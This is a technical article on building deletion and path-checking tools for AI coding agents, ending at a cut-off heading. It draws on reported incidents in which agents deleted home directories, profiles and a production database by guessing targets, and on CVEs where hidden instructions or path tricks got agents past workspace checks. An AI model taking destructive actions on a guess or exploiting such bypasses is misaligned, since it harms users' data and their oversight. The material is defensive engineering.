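Ana probably wouldn't read every such prompt, given how few dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study blocked. Software can check the expanded list more dependably because it can compare every path with a rule. But the list doesn't show where a link leads. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which an agent deleted about 48,000 live files through Windows junctions, a type of directory link.

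Harnesses can expand only simple commands in advance. In `rm -rf "$(find_old_builds)"`, the target is the output of another program, so the harness would have to run that program to learn what the command deletes. A script can also change a variable several times before using it in a deletion. For such commands, the harness should report that it can't determine the target rather than treat the unexpanded text as harmless.

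### Directories that no call may delete

No ordinary task requires an agent to delete the root of the file system, the user's home directory or the whole workspace, so a tool can refuse to delete them without knowing the task. *The blast radius principle* puts `rm -rf ~/` in the category "never allowed, under any framing". The tool should also refuse to delete any directory that contains a protected one, because deleting `/home` also deletes `/home/ana`.

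```python
import os
import pwd
from pathlib import Path

HOME = Path(pwd.getpwuid(os.getuid()).pw_dir)
WORKSPACE = Path("/home/ana/project")

def refuse_protected(target):
    for directory in (HOME, WORKSPACE):
        if target == directory or target in directory.parents:
            raise ValueError(f"{target} is protected. No files were deleted.")
```

Here `target` must be an absolute path with every `..` already resolved. The root doesn't need its own entry because it contains both directories.

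The code gets the home directory from the system's list of users. Python's `Path.home()` reads the `HOME` variable, which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine. If an agent set `HOME` to `/tmp/test-home` and the check used that value, it would protect the temporary directory and leave the real one exposed.

A wildcard can get around the rule. After expansion, `~/*` is a list of directories such as `/home/ana/Documents`, and none of them is the home directory. Ana's list includes her workspace, so the tool refuses the call, but somebody whose workspace is elsewhere would lose nearly everything in their home directory except hidden files. The tool should therefore also refuse a wildcard placed directly inside a protected directory. That would block `rm -rf *` in the workspace, which people sometimes want to run. As a compromise for that command, *The blast radius principle* suggests moving the files to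 the trash and looking at them before destroying anything.

### The defences against the five deletions

| Deletion | File tool without expansion | Argument list | `set -u` or `:?` | Check of the expanded target | Protected directories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directory named `~` | Prevents it | Deletes the right directory | No effect | Reveals the home directory | Prevents it |
| Stray `~/` | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect | Reveals the home directory | Prevents it |
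| `$HOME` after an attempt to redefine it | Prevents it if the call contains `$HOME` | Prevents it if no shell runs | No effect | Reveals the home directory | Prevents it |
| Variable reused in a test | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect before the script runs | Prevents it only if the script's cleanup uses the check |
| Log run as a script | Prevents it if the agent reads the log with a file tool | No effect if the list starts with `bash` | No effect | No effect | No effect in the harness |

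The standard safeguards for shell scripts, `set -u` and `:?`, would not have stopped any of the five publicised accidents. Two of the commands contained no variable, and in the other cases the variable had a value. The safeguards are still worth using because they protect against the `/*` accident. But people who lose files to an agent seem to lose them more often because of a variable or shortcut that works as designed, though five accidents are too few to say how much more often.

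Rejecting unresolved variables would not have been enough to protect `$HOME` either. If the harness had expanded the variable before the call reached `delete_files`, the tool would have received an ordinary path such as `/Users/matt`, so it also has to detect that this is a home directory. A tool that never expands variables would have stopped the call only if the argument still contained the variable's name and the model used the tool instead of the shell.

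In July, OpenAI's Sottiaux announced a change to the instructions that Codex gives the model, more guidance towards safer permission settings, and "additional harness safeguards", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that by August, OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it and that users can no longer switch on full access by accident.

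The check on the target is the most valuable of these measures because it still works when the model does not follow its instructions. The rule about system variables is too narrow to have helped Guillemot, whose script could have copied the home directory's path into a variable with any name.

His script already had a working check for protected directories, but the cleanup deleted files without calling it. If every deletion in the script had gone through one function that included the check, the cleanup would have failed with an error. Ana's harness can't enforce this from outside the script, because the tool call only starts the test script and contains no deletion to inspect.

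With the log, the harness would have had even less information to check, because the command named a log file and the deletion was somewhere in the file's text. Vaughan proposes checking that a file in the program position is a program, which would have caught this case. He also recommends using a hook, a small script that the harness runs at a fixed point, to block commands that run log files. But his example hook runs after the tool has been used, when the files would already be gone, so it would need to run before the command. He is more convincing about the forbidden examples, because Bash would have had no `rm -rf $HOME` to run if OpenAI had described the command in words.

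When a deletion happens inside a script or results from a misread log, the limit has to apply to the running process. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a sandbox that works this way, with a workspace setting that allows writes only within the workspace.

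## Names and paths that fit more than one target

A sandbox that confines writes to the workspace doesn't stop a tool from deleting the wrong directory when two directories inside it match the same name. Suppose Ana's project contains `build/cache` and `web/cache`, and she asks the agent to clear "the cache". The model sends `cache`, and the tool searches the project for a directory of that name. Which one it deletes may depend on the order in which the disk lists them.

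A tool that changes something should act only when its argument identifies exactly one object:

```
matches = every object the argument could refer to

no match:          change nothing, report where the tool looked
one match:         act on it
several matches:   change nothing, return the candidates
```

It is easy to build a tool that can't report more than one match, because many lookup functions stop at the first. Python's `find` method for text returns one position even if the text occurs twenty times, and a database query that ends in `LIMIT 1` returns one row even if several fit.

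The candidates should come with enough detail to choose between them:

```text
"cache" matches 2 directories. No files were deleted.
- /home/ana/project/build/cache   143 files, changed today
- /home/ana/project/web/cache     2,310 files, changed in March
```

If Ana has been discussing the website all morning, the model can pick the second. Otherwise it has to ask her. A call that deliberately covers many files, such as one with a wildcard, can apply the same rule to each name after expansion.

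### Relative paths after a change of directory

A relative path can be ambiguous even when it includes directory names. After the agent runs `cd web`, `build/cache` refers to `web/build/cache` instead of the project's own `build/cache`, and both may exist. If the harness keeps one shell open, later shell commands also run in `web`, but the file tools may use a different working directory. `rm -rf build` in the shell and a `delete_files` call for `build` can therefore delete different directories in the same session.

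When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programming tasks in 2024, the model sometimes got relative paths wrong after the agent had left the root directory, so the developers made the editing tool require absolute paths. Anthropic listed this change among those that improved performance but gave no error counts. Ken Huang (2026) argues in *Chapter 4* of a book on agents that the harness itself must turn every relative path into one absolute path before it accesses the disk, and do so consistently across hundreds of calls, some of them parallel.

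Absolute paths have caused trouble too. The bug report *Subagents should use project-local relative paths for repo operations* describes how the coding agent opencode can treat an absolute path inside the project as if it were outside. It then asks for permission in the main window while the subordinate agent appears to hang. The permission check is at fault, but developers who want short paths can also use them safely. The tool can accept `build/cache` as long as it always starts from the workspace root, never from the current directory, and includes the absolute path in its reply.

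The path `.`, which means the current directory, needs its own rejection rule because it always matches exactly one thing, so a check for multiple matches won't catch it. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that the agent tried to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` and deleted nearly everything in the workspace. The command passed through PowerShell and then `cmd`, the older Windows shell. The user suspects that the folder's name was lost along the way and that the deletion was applied to the current directory instead. Nobody has confirmed this, but the command relied on a backslash to escape a quotation mark, which doesn't work in PowerShell. The user proposes that agents reject any destructive command whose resolved target is empty, `.`, `..` or `*`.

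### One file under several spellings

Two names that differ only in capitalization may refer to one file or two, depending on the file system. Linux normally treats `README.md` and `Readme.md` as different files, while Windows and macOS treat them as the same file by default. If a colleague on Linux adds both to the same project directory, Ana's Mac can hold only one of them there.

Accented letters cause a similar problem, but the difference is invisible on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent the "é" in `café.txt` as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. macOS treats the two forms as the same name. Windows treats them as different names, and so does Linux normally, because it compares the stored bytes. One directory can therefore contain both files on those systems. A list of candidates would show `café.txt` twice,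 so it should include the file sizes or character codes to help distinguish them.

Windows has several further ways to write a path:

| Path in the call | What Windows normally opens |
| --- | --- |
| `C:build` | `build` in the current directory of drive C, which may not be `C:\build` |
| `\build` | `build` at the root of the current drive |
| `BUILD-~1` | A directory with a longer name, such as `build-cache-old` |
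| `notes.txt.` | `notes.txt`, because Windows drops the final dot |

The third form is a short name, which Windows can generate for very old programs. It usually consists of the first six characters of the full name, a tilde and a number. The number depends on which names already existed, so `BUILD-~1` may be `build-cache-old` on one computer and `build-cache-new` on another. Ana's check for unexpanded shorthand lets it through because the tilde isn't at the start.

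A tool on Windows can reject drive-relative paths and names that end in a dot or a space, because hardly any real files require them. For files that exist, it should check whether two paths lead to the same file instead of comparing the paths as text. Python's `os.path.samefile` does this by comparing the numbers the file system uses to identify each file.

Such a comparison might have saved a developer's files in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* recounts a Reddit post by a user who had asked for a backup. The agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users` is another way to write `C:\Users`. It seems to have mistaken the unfamiliar path for a misplaced backup, and it deleted the user's whole profile directory. The path matched exactly one directory, so a tool that only counted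 matches would have allowed the deletion.

### Capital letters and a protected file in Cursor

Attackers can deliberately use alternative spellings of a path. The code editor Cursor asked the user for confirmation before its agent changed certain configuration files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which can tell Cursor to start a program. The check was case-sensitive. According to the security company Lakera, whose researcher Brett Gustafson found the flaw, a request to write `.cUrSoR/mcp.json` went through without a prompt, although both names refer to the same file on a Mac or Windows computer. `.cursor/./mcp.json` also bypassed the check, because a single dot in the middle of a path doesn't change which file it refers to.

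An attacker who hid instructions in text the agent read could thus have made Cursor run a program of their choice. NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) records a severity of 8.1 out of 10. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalising paths and ignoring case in the comparison. A separate record that GCVE (2025) reproduces describes the same kind of flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, where the file was `cli.json`. If all such checks shared one comparison function, it would be harder for developers to fix one and miss another.

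Protective rules and target lookups need different string comparisons. A rule that guards a file should ignore case on every system, since the worst result on Linux is an unnecessary prompt about a different file. A tool that looks for something to delete should follow the file system's own case rules, or on Linux it might delete `Readme.md` when the call named `README.md`. This lesson is more useful than Lakera's conclusion that protections should consider intent rather than syntax, which seems strange given that better string comparison fixed the flaw.

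`samefile` would not have been enough for Cursor, because it only compares existing files and the attacker could create a protected file that did not exist yet.

### Moving a file to a name that may not exist

The command `mv report.txt archive` can do three things. If `archive` is a directory, `mv` moves the file into it. If `archive` doesn't exist, `mv` renames `report.txt` to `archive`. If `archive` is a file, `mv` normally overwrites it.

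The second meaning is dangerous when an agent moves several files one at a time and wrongly believes it has created the directory. The first file is renamed `archive`, and each later file overwrites the previous one. Every command reports success, but only the last file is left.

Writing the destination as `archive/`, with a slash, makes `mv` fail if no such directory exists. In a tool of her own, Ana can separate the two meanings in the schema:

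```json
{
  "source": "/home/ana/project/report.txt",
  "into_directory": "/home/ana/project/archive",
  "new_name": "report.txt",
  "overwrite": false
}
```

The tool returns an error if `into_directory` is missing or is a file, or if the new name already exists there and `overwrite` is false.

### Text edits, contacts and databases

The exactly-one-match rule has been common in text editing for some time. In the 2024 agent, Anthropic's edit tool replaced old text with new text only if the old text occurred exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model received an error and could try again. This was the most reliable way of specifying an edit that the developers tried. If Ana's settings file contains `timeout = 30` for both staging (the test copy of a system) and production (the live one), the model has to include the line above it to identify which setting to change. For changing both,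 a field such as `expected_matches: 2` is safer than "replace all" because the edit fails if there is a third match.

Names of people are harder, because the model may choose between matching people before it writes the call. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch. The models always chose the right tool, but in 26.0% of runs they acted on the wrong person, document or event, or on one of several that fitted equally well. The rate was the same when they were given a list of retrieved candidates. The experiment required an action in these runs, so an agent that is free to ask for clarification might do better.

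In April 2026 a coding agent made this kind of mistake with the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest usable copy elsewhere was three months old. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. A model's later account of its reasons may be wrong.

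Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes Crane's complaint that Railway's interface had "no environment scoping". Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the access token was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reports a similar confusion in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

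### Identifiers, environments and preconditions

The PocketOS call would have passed a test for exactly one match, because it named a single volume. The software needed a second piece of information to compare with the first. A call can supply several kinds:

| Added to the call | Mistake it catches | Mistake it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable identifier | Two objects have the same name | The model copied the identifier of the wrong object |
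| Required environment | The object belongs to another environment | The model is also wrong about the environment |
| Expected version or content hash | The object has changed since the model read it | The model read the wrong object |

A stable identifier stays the same when somebody renames the object. Long random identifiers are better than consecutive numbers because a random identifier with one wrong digit will almost certainly match nothing, while an agent that writes 1043 instead of 1042 will probably reach another real customer. Nobody can recognise a random identifier in an approval prompt, so the harness should look up the object's name and show both.

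The server has to compare the environment field with its own records. If the model sends `"environment": "staging"` with the identifier of a production volume, the server returns an error, and it should do the same if both environments use the volume. If Railway's interface had worked this way, the agent's reported guess would have produced an error. A call would still succeed if the model looked up the volume first and copied the word "production" into the field, but a person or an automated rule could then check for that word.

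A precondition states what the object should look like when the tool acts. Web servers have long supported one, in which a client sends the version it last saw and the server refuses the change if its own version differs. A content hash, a short code computed from the content, serves the same purpose for files. Ana can add one to `delete_files`. The preview returns a hash of the absolute path and the list of files, and the real deletion has to repeat it:

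```json
{
  "path": "build/cache",
  "recursive": true,
  "dry_run": false,
  "max_files": 200,
  "expected_listing": "9f2c41d07ab3"
}
```

If a 144th file has appeared, or the working directory has changed and the path now leads to another cache, the hash no longer matches and the tool deletes nothing. The model can't guess the hash, so the field also forces it to run the preview, though it could still proceed without reading the preview.

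### Whether models ask when a request is unclear

All of this assumes that the model looks at the candidates and asks the user if it can't decide. Studies from 2026 suggest that models often guess instead.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied the wording of the instruction while keeping each task's environment fixed. When the instruction named a unique target, agents touched a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one", that rose to 75.1%. The agents acted only a little less often, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%. Moving the task to a shared or production system made almost no difference to whether they acted.

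How often an agent asked the user a question depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode asked in 1.7% of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness offers a more prominent way to ask. Agents asked more as the target became vaguer, but vaguer intentions had no such steady effect. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that sees several possible targets has a concrete question to ask the user, which is a good reason for tools to return the candidates.

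*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each on unclear tasks for 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the session for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, by which point an agent may already have changed the wrong thing.

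More recent models have not obviously solved this. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses. When the instructions left it unclear which data or source to use, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.8%, and average token use rose from about 107,000 to 181,000. Across all kinds of unclear task, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Nobody answered the questions in this experiment, so some runs failed because the agent was waiting for a reply.

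Agents that can ask for missing information may still overlook gaps and ask irrelevant questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that each lacked three to five pieces of information, and the agents could discover these gaps only by starting work. On database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing information, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 had the same share of relevant questions but found only 23% of the gaps. With three attempts at each task, Claude solved 91% when it had all the information and 39% when it had to ask for it. After training that rewarded relevant questions, a smaller model found more of the gaps and asked a higher share of relevant questions.

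The best results come from a test that requires models to ask for clarification. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructed models to question a simulated client before writing any software, then tested how well they understood what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%. The comparison with the other studies is loose because these were newer models on different tasks, but the result supports building the requirement to ask into the tool. A model that rarely asks unprompted may ask sensible questions once an error message leaves it no other way to proceed.

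### What the rule costs

Every refusal adds at least one call, and some add a question for the user. Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested a version of the rule for vague references, where no exact comparison is possible. The agent may act only if its best candidate is convincing in itself and clearly better than the next one:

```
score(best) > threshold
score(best) - score(second) > margin
```

With a threshold of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.90 and 0.40 would pass, but 0.90 and 0.85 would not. In the experiment, the models followed written instructions based on this idea and did not calculate scores. Actions on the wrong target fell to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%.

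The study reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible candidate. By its figures, the agents held back in 68.3% of runs. These included the 8.3% of runs in which nobody could have worked out the target, but in the other 60%, the context contained the answer. Ana would soon stop reading questions that came that often. When the models had to act, they never confused similar customer accounts or versions of a document, and nearly all of their mistakes involved calendar events or truly ambiguous requests. A rule that let them settle the easy cases from context would have been much less tiresome.

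Rejecting ambiguous targets interrupts far fewer calls when the targets are given as exact paths or identifiers, because most of these match only one object. If several objects match and the action is easy to undo, the tool can let the model choose among them.

A model may still pick the first candidate just to get past the error. Its second call then contains a complete, valid path, so the tool can't detect whether the model guessed. Ana can test for this habit by reversing the order of the candidates and checking whether the model's choice changes. For deletions and payments, the harness can show the candidates directly to the user and insert the identifier the user selects.

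## Testing whether a path lies inside the workspace

Even when a path is unambiguous, the tool still has to check that it leads inside the workspace, `/home/ana/project`. The most obvious one-line checks accept some paths that lead outside it.

The table shows what four versions of the check do with four paths, all of which lead outside the workspace. In the last two paths, `link` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/cache`.

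| Path, after `/home/ana/` | Text prefix | Whole components | `..` removed as text | Canonical path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `project-secrets/plan.txt` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `project/../client-site` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `project/link/report.txt` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `project/link/../notes.txt` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

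### Directories with similar names

The simplest check asks whether the path starts with the text of the workspace path:

```python
path.startswith("/home/ana/project")
```

This is true of `/home/ana/project-secrets/plan.txt`, because the test compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends.

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which lets a model read and write files in directories the user has listed, used this test until July 2025. In *EscapeRoute*, Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate quotes the faulty line and describes how the server gave access to a neighbouring directory whose name began with that of a permitted one. He reported the fault on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July.

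The fault is listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives its severity as 7.3 out of 10 and the fixed versions as 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01. In the maintainers' advisory, *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix*, dsp-ant (2025) lists 0.6.3 as the patched version under the older numbering but recommends upgrading to 0.6.4. Both sources list 2025.7.01 as fixed, which Beber writes as 2025.7.1, so users should have at least that version.

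The repaired logic accepts a path if it equals the permitted directory or starts with that directory followed by a separator:

```python
path == root or path.startswith(root + "/")
```

Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a third-party copy of such a function. The function needs a special case when the permitted directory is `/`, because adding a separator gives `//`, and no normalised path starts with that. It needs another for Windows drives such as `C:\`. Python's `is_relative_to` avoids these special cases by splitting both paths into components and comparing the lists.

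Claude Code had the same fault, CVE-2025-54794, in versions before 0.2.111. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker needed a directory with a matching prefix, or a way to create one, and a way to get untrusted text into the model's context. Wiz's *CVE-2025-54794* credits Beber with this discovery too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 7.7 under version 4.0 of the scoring system and 9.1 under version 3. The scores differ enough that they are only a rough guide to how serious the fault was.

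Developers can easily reintroduce the prefix test. In August 2025, stefanpolenz-neurawork complained in *filesystem* that the updated Filesystem server rejected nearly every first call. The server was resolving relative paths from its own working directory, `C:\Windows\system32`, instead of the directory the user had permitted. The user diagnosed this with Claude's help and proposed an untested patch that sensibly resolved relative paths from the permitted directories. But the patch checked the result with `startsWith(dir)`, a test Anthropic had removed for security reasons about six weeks earlier.

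### Two dots, and two dots after a link

Comparing components handles `project-secrets` correctly, but it accepts `/home/ana/project/../client-site`. The first three components, `home`, `ana` and `project`, match the workspace path, and the comparison doesn't account for the fourth, `..`, which leads back out.

Some tools may not check whether a path lies inside the workspace. zenniskayy (2026), in *Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, reports that the agent tools in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building code editors, write to paths supplied by the model without this check. Both the account and the severity rating of 8.8 are the reporter's own.

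An apparent solution is to remove each `..` together with the component before it, as Python's `os.path.normpath` does. `/home/ana/project/../client-site` becomes `/home/ana/client-site`, which the comparison rejects. But this works only if the component before the `..` is an ordinary directory. With `link/../notes.txt`, Linux goes through these steps:

```text
start        /home/ana/project
link         /srv/shared/cache
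..           /srv/shared
notes.txt    /srv/shared/notes.txt
```

In the path `/home/ana/project/link/../notes.txt`, `link` is a symbolic link to a shared cache. Linux follows the link before it reaches the `..`, so the path leads to `notes.txt` in the cache's parent directory. `normpath` deletes `link/..` and returns `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`. If the tool checks that path and then opens the original one, it opens a different file from the one it checked.

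Testing this by hand can be confusing. In Bash, `cd link/..` leads back to `/home/ana/project`, because `cd` normally removes `link/..` as text without following the link. But `cat link/../notes.txt` prints the shared file. Windows normally removes `..` before it opens a file, so the same path would stay inside the workspace there.

The tool could open the shortened path instead of the original. That makes `link/../notes.txt` safe, though the tool may then open a different file from the one the model had seen. Shortening doesn't change `link/report.txt`, which has no `..` to remove and still leads outside the workspace.

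Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, a page about the official Python SDK, documents a text check that counts path components instead of shortening the path. It adds one for each ordinary component, subtracts one for each `..`, and rejects the path if the total falls below zero. It correctly accepts `1.0..2.0`, where the dots are part of a name. It also accepts `link/../notes.txt`, whose total goes from one to zero and back to one. The page recommends using `safe_join` instead whenever the developer knows the root directory, because `safe_join` also catches links that lead outside that directory.

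### Resolving the path before comparing it

`safe_join` first turns the path into a canonical path, which contains no links and no `..`. It works through the path from left to right. When it finds a link, it continues from the link's destination, and when it finds `..`, it moves up to the parent of the directory it has reached. If a link holds a relative path, that path starts from the directory that contains the link. Comparing the components of the canonical path with those of the workspace then gives the right answer for every path in the first table.

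Python's `Path.resolve()` follows symbolic links, but Node's `path.resolve()` only makes a path absolute and processes `.` and `..` as text. The similar names can mislead JavaScript developers, who need `fs.realpath()` to follow links. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026), version 3.4.0 of the server fast-filesystem-mcp relied on `path.resolve()`, so a link in a permitted directory could give access to restricted files. The record lists a severity of 7.5.

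Resolving the path after the check is no better. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366* describes another file server that checked the unresolved path and then passed it to Node's reading function, which follows links.

The check should therefore return the canonical path, and the tool should use only that path. In the repaired Filesystem server, whose code Glama also hosts, the tools call `validatePath` and use the path it returns, and `move_file` does this for both the source and the destination. If a developer forgets to check one path argument, checking the others is of little use. The PyPI page for the Python package *fsguard mcp* mentions a later fault of this kind in the protocol's Git server, where a setting meant to confine the server to one repository did not check the repository path in the call.

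The workspace path needs to be resolved too. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If Ana's workspace were `/tmp/project`, its notes would have the canonical path `/private/tmp/project/notes.txt`, and the check would reject every file in the project. That is safe, but somebody would soon go back to comparing unresolved paths to make the files accessible. The Filesystem server resolves its permitted directories when it starts. On Windows, resolving a path on a network drive can replace the drive letter with a network address, so the same function should resolve both the workspace path and the target path.

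A canonical check also rejects links that Ana created on purpose, perhaps to keep large data files on another disk. She can allow these by adding their destination to the list of permitted directories. Links in her project still don't give the agent access to anything outside the listed directories.

### Files that do not exist yet

Suppose Ana's agent also has a `write_file` tool, and the model calls it to create `reports/2026/october.txt`. The project's `reports` directory is empty. Node's `realpath` and Go's `EvalSymlinks` fail on a path that doesn't exist, so the tool can't use them to get the file's canonical path.

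The solution is to go up the path until something exists, resolve that part, and add the missing names back:

```text
reports/2026/october.txt     does not exist
reports/2026                 does not exist
reports                      exists: /home/ana/project/reports

missing names                2026, october.txt
canonical path               /home/ana/project/reports/2026/october.txt
```

The missing part of the path can't contain a link, because nothing exists there. It could contain `..`, as in `drafts/../notes.txt` when `drafts` doesn't exist. Linux would refuse to open that path, but a tool that creates missing directories first might succeed. If the check rejects any `..` in the missing part, it doesn't have to work out what the `..` would mean.

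The Filesystem server tried to do something similar, and an error in how it handled failures caused the second vulnerability that Beber reported, CVE-2025-53109. In simplified form, the old code was:

```text
try:
    real = canonical path of the requested path
    if real is outside the permitted directories:
        raise an error, "access denied"
    return real

if anything in the block above raised an error:
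    parent = canonical path of the directory that contains the requested path
    if parent is outside the permitted directories:
        raise an error, "access denied"
    return the requested path, unresolved
```

The second block was meant for new files, but it caught every error from the first block, including "access denied". If the requested path was a link inside the workspace that pointed outside it, the first block correctly refused it. The second block then checked the directory containing the link, which was inside the workspace, and returned the unresolved path. The tool opened that path, and the operating system followed the link.

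OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists the same severity (7.3) and fixed versions for the link fault as for the prefix fault. Beber considers the link fault more serious, with good reason. The prefix fault gave access only to paths that started with the text of a permitted path, while the link fault could lead to any file that the server's user account could open. The official scores don't reflect this difference because the two records rate each factor identically. The PyPI page gives 8.4 for the link fault, without explaining where the figure comes from. When the records appeared, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had noted no exploitation of either fault, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025).

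During Beber's tests, Claude read files in a directory that was not on its list of permitted directories. It noticed this only afterwards, and commented that it might be a "security vulnerability".

A safe version of the code needs three changes. A refusal should end the check, so that no later block can reverse it. Only a "does not exist" error should trigger the rule for new files. The function should return the resolved parent with the new name attached, never the original text. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a Go version of the server, makes the second change by returning every error except one for a missing path.

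### Links to missing files, and other failures

The parent has to go through the resolver as well. For `link/new.txt`, the parent's path, `/home/ana/project/link`, appears to be inside the workspace, but the new file would end up in `/srv/shared/cache`. According to GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026), versions of the open-source agent OpenClaw up to 2026.2.23 mishandled this combination of a linked parent and a missing last component in the code that decides which directories its sandbox may use.

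Another fault in OpenClaw involved a link whose destination did not exist yet. Suppose `pending` is a link in Ana's project that points to `/srv/shared/new.txt`, which doesn't exist. Resolving `pending` produces the same "does not exist" error as resolving the name of a new file. Python's `exists()` also returns false, because it follows the link. The tool therefore treats `pending` as an unused name in the workspace, approves it, and creates a file in the shared directory.

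GCVE's *GHSA-MGRQ-9F93-WPP5* (2026) states that the first write could get past OpenClaw's check in this way. A second write would presumably have failed, because the check could resolve the destination once it existed. A test that writes to an existing file through the link would therefore have missed the problem. The developers fixed it in version 2026.2.26, and OSV's *CVE-2026-32055* (2026) lists a severity of 7.2. OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes a related fault in the same program. Google's Gemini CLI had a similar fault, and in August 2025 scidomino (2025) proposed fixing it by resolving the canonical path even when the file does not exist.

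To detect such a link, the tool has to examine the entry itself without following it, as the function `lstat` does. `lstat` succeeds on `pending`, which shows that the name is already in use. The tool can then either resolve the link's destination and check that, or refuse the call. Refusing is simpler, and few people need to create a file through a link with a missing destination.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), Cursor's agent resolved a path before writing to it in versions before 3.0, but if resolution failed, it used the original path without asking for approval. Resolution could fail because the destination was missing or because Cursor lacked permission to read part of the path. INCIBE rates the fault as critical.

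A program should refuse a path when a permission error, a loop of links or anything unexpected stops it from working out where the path leads, because it can't tell whether the path lies inside the workspace. A missing file is the one ordinary exception, and only because the program can still resolve the directory that will contain it. This rule will occasionally reject a legitimate file on an unreliable network drive, but the model can report the error or try again.

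### The complete check

The function below puts these rules together. It is written in Python, but the same steps work in JavaScript or Go.

```python
import os
from pathlib import Path

WORKSPACE = Path("/home/ana/project").resolve(strict=True)

def locate(text):
    if not text or "\0" in text:
        raise ValueError("the path is empty or contains a null byte")

    # Find the deepest part of the path that exists.
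    # lstat looks at a link itself and does not follow it.
    current = WORKSPACE / text
    missing = []
    while True:
        try:
            os.lstat(current)
            break
        except FileNotFoundError:
            missing.append(current.name)
            current = current.parent

    if ".." in missing:
        raise ValueError("'..' follows a directory that does not exist")

    # Raises an error for a loop or a link to a missing file.
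    real = current.resolve(strict=True)
    target = real.joinpath(*reversed(missing))

    if not target.is_relative_to(WORKSPACE):
        raise ValueError(f"{target} is outside {WORKSPACE}")
    return target
```

The function catches only `FileNotFoundError`, and only around the call to `lstat`. Any other error stops the function, and the calling code has to report a refusal. The function also rejects any path containing a null byte, with a clear message, because JSON can contain this zero-valued character and operating systems treat it as the end of a path.

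`WORKSPACE / text` makes relative paths start from the workspace, whatever the server's working directory is. If `text` is an absolute path, Python silently discards `WORKSPACE` and keeps only `text`. This is safe here because the comparison comes afterwards, and it lets the model use full paths. `safe_join` is more cautious and rejects absolute paths.

In Python, a shorter version is possible:

```python
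target = (WORKSPACE / text).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(WORKSPACE):
    raise ValueError("outside the workspace")
```

Without `strict=True`, Python resolves as much of the path as it can and appends the rest. It also follows a link to a missing file, so it would catch `pending`. `safe_join` works this way and is a good choice for most tools. The longer version is stricter about errors, since the lenient `resolve()` can continue past a component it isn't allowed to inspect.

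The result is correct only when the check runs, because somebody could replace a directory with a link before the tool uses the path. Deletion needs an additional rule, because deleting a link normally removes the link but not its destination.

### Paths to test

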